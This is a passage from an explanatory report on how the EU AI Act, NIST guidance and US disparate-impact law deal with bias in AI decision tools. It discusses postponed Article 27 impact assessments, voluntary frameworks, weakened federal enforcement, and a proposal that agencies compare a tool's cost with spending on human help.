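### Rules about the model and rules about its use

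Lawmakers can require an organisation to test its model, to examine how it uses the model, or both. New York City's hiring law requires testing, through audits that compare a tool's results across groups. The European Union's AI Act requires both, and puts the strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, lending, welfare and criminal justice.

A company that develops a high-risk system has to examine its data for bias, test its accuracy and design it so that people can oversee it. Article 27 puts a separate duty on some of the organisations that use such systems. Before first use, they have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment that describes:

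- the process in which they will use the system;
- how long and how often they will use it;
- the groups of people it is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to those people;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain.

The organisation then has to notify a public authority of the results. This comes much closer to examining the whole decision process than comparing selection rates does. A city that planned to screen welfare applicants would have to describe both the flag and the investigations that follow it.

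Article 27 applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that assess people's credit or price their life or health insurance. It does not cover most private employers, even though hiring tools are on the high-risk list. A company that screens applicants through a vendor like pymetrics has other duties under the Act, but it does not normally have to assess the tool's effect on fundamental rights.

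#### A postponed duty

No organisation has to carry out an Article 27 assessment yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, the amendments were in force by the end of July. *AI Act*, a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for hiring, credit, welfare and the other listed uses.

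The delay was partly due to missing technical standards. A developer that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the Act, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first relevant standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the others.

EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position of digital rights and human rights groups that opposed the amendments, points out a perverse incentive. Systems already on the market before December 2027 may escape the full duties unless someone modifies them substantially, so a vendor with an unfair older tool might avoid a major repair because it would bring the tool under the rules. Public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

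The amendments kept the Article 27 assessment, but an organisation may now refer to its data protection assessment for the parts that overlap. This could reduce duplicate paperwork. EDRi worries that organisations will treat the data protection assessment as a substitute, even though many of these assessments focus on data security. A welfare office could store applicants' bank records securely and still delay payments to people who had done nothing wrong.

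Another amendment makes some technical remedies easier. EU data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, which engineers may need to detect or correct a bias. The Act now lets more organisations process such data for that purpose, including those that use a tool but did not develop it, and those whose systems are not high-risk. They have to show that the processing is necessary, limit reuse of the data, keep them secure and eventually delete them. This addresses the conflict described at the start, where a ban on collecting data on race stopped an engineer's correction from working. EDRi objects that the amendment will make the use of sensitive data routine, and that regulators have few ways to supervise systems outside the high-risk category. Migrants may also be reluctant to tell an office where they were born if it investigates them more often than others.

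Critics disagree about what is wrong with the new law. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the original Act too demanding and complains that the amendments are mostly cosmetic and only buy time. EDRi thinks the amendments weaken protections that no one has tried yet. Neither side has evidence of how well an Article 27 assessment works, because the duty to carry one out has never applied.

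#### Guidance that binds nobody

The clearest official statement of the sociotechnical view in the United States is Special Publication 1270, issued in March 2022 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that writes technical standards. It divides bias in AI into three kinds. Statistical and computational bias comes from unrepresentative data or from the model. Human bias includes the mental shortcuts of the people who build a tool or read its results. Systemic bias comes from institutions whose normal procedures favour some groups. NIST observes that most efforts deal only with the first kind and recommends that organisations consider all three.

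NIST repeated the idea in its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023, which describes AI systems as "inherently socio-technical in nature". Chen and Metcalf quote this description and argue that fine-tuning a model, documenting it and correcting its data are all necessary, but that rules limited to these steps imply that a developer's responsibility ends with the technical system.

Both documents are voluntary. A county buying a court-date tool could follow them or write them into the contract, but no law requires it to. Their political support has also weakened. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House called on NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework.

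#### Disparate impact after April 2025

Under US discrimination law, the results of a decision matter more than the model used to make it. The doctrine of disparate impact applies to any neutral practice, whether an algorithm, an interview or a height requirement.

On 23 April 2025, an executive order called *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* directed federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. It could not repeal the doctrine in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act in 1991. Rejected applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the federal government, and a single applicant rarely has the data to show a disparity.

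The change goes further for public services. Title VI of the same Act covers organisations that receive federal money, such as schools, hospitals and police departments. Its disparate-impact rules were in regulations rather than the statute, and in December 2025 the Justice Department rescinded its own. Since a 2001 Supreme Court decision, individuals could not sue under such regulations and depended on federal agencies to enforce them. A patient passed over by a hospital's software therefore probably has a weaker claim under federal civil rights law than an applicant rejected by hiring software.

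### Whether any rule requires both remedies

The table compares the general rules as they stand in December 2026.

| Rule | Who has to act | What they examine | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, developers' duties | Developers of high-risk systems | Data, accuracy and design | Applies to the listed uses from December 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, providers of public services, and some lenders and insurers | The process, the people affected, oversight and complaints | Applies from December 2027 |
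| NIST Special Publication 1270 | Nobody | Data, human judgement and institutions | Voluntary |
| Title VII disparate impact | Employers | Whether a practice harms one group and whether they can justify it | In force, with low federal priority |

None of these rules requires anyone to pair a technical remedy with a social one. Article 27 comes closest, because it requires an organisation to say what it will do if harm occurs. But a welfare office could meet that requirement by describing its complaints procedure, without shortening the delays that an investigation causes or hiring staff to help people with their forms. Under Title VII, a rejected applicant can point to a less discriminatory alternative, which might be a new cut-off or a different way to assess people, but the employer does not have to consider how the cut-off and the assessment would work together.

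The US transplant network required both a technical and a social remedy when it banned the race-based kidney formula and ordered hospitals to restore lost waiting time. But those rules dealt with one known error. A legislature writing a law for all high-risk systems cannot specify in advance which social remedy should accompany each model.

A general duty to pair remedies would also waste effort where one remedy is enough, as with court reminders that go to every defendant. Lawmakers could instead require an agency, before it buys a tool, to publish a comparison with what the same money would achieve if spent on more places or better help. The agency would also have to name the official who can change what happens to people after they receive a score. Under this rule, Amsterdam would have had to compare the cost of Smart Check with the cost of staff to contact residents in person.

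An agency could fill in such a comparison carelessly. Narayanan thinks the AI Act may likewise meet with "compliance theater". Outsiders can check the comparison only if they know what the data, the model and each additional place cost, and Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues note that organisations do not always collect the cost of prediction. A law requiring agencies to record those costs would be a modest first step, and would give managers the figures they need to choose between a better model and more help.
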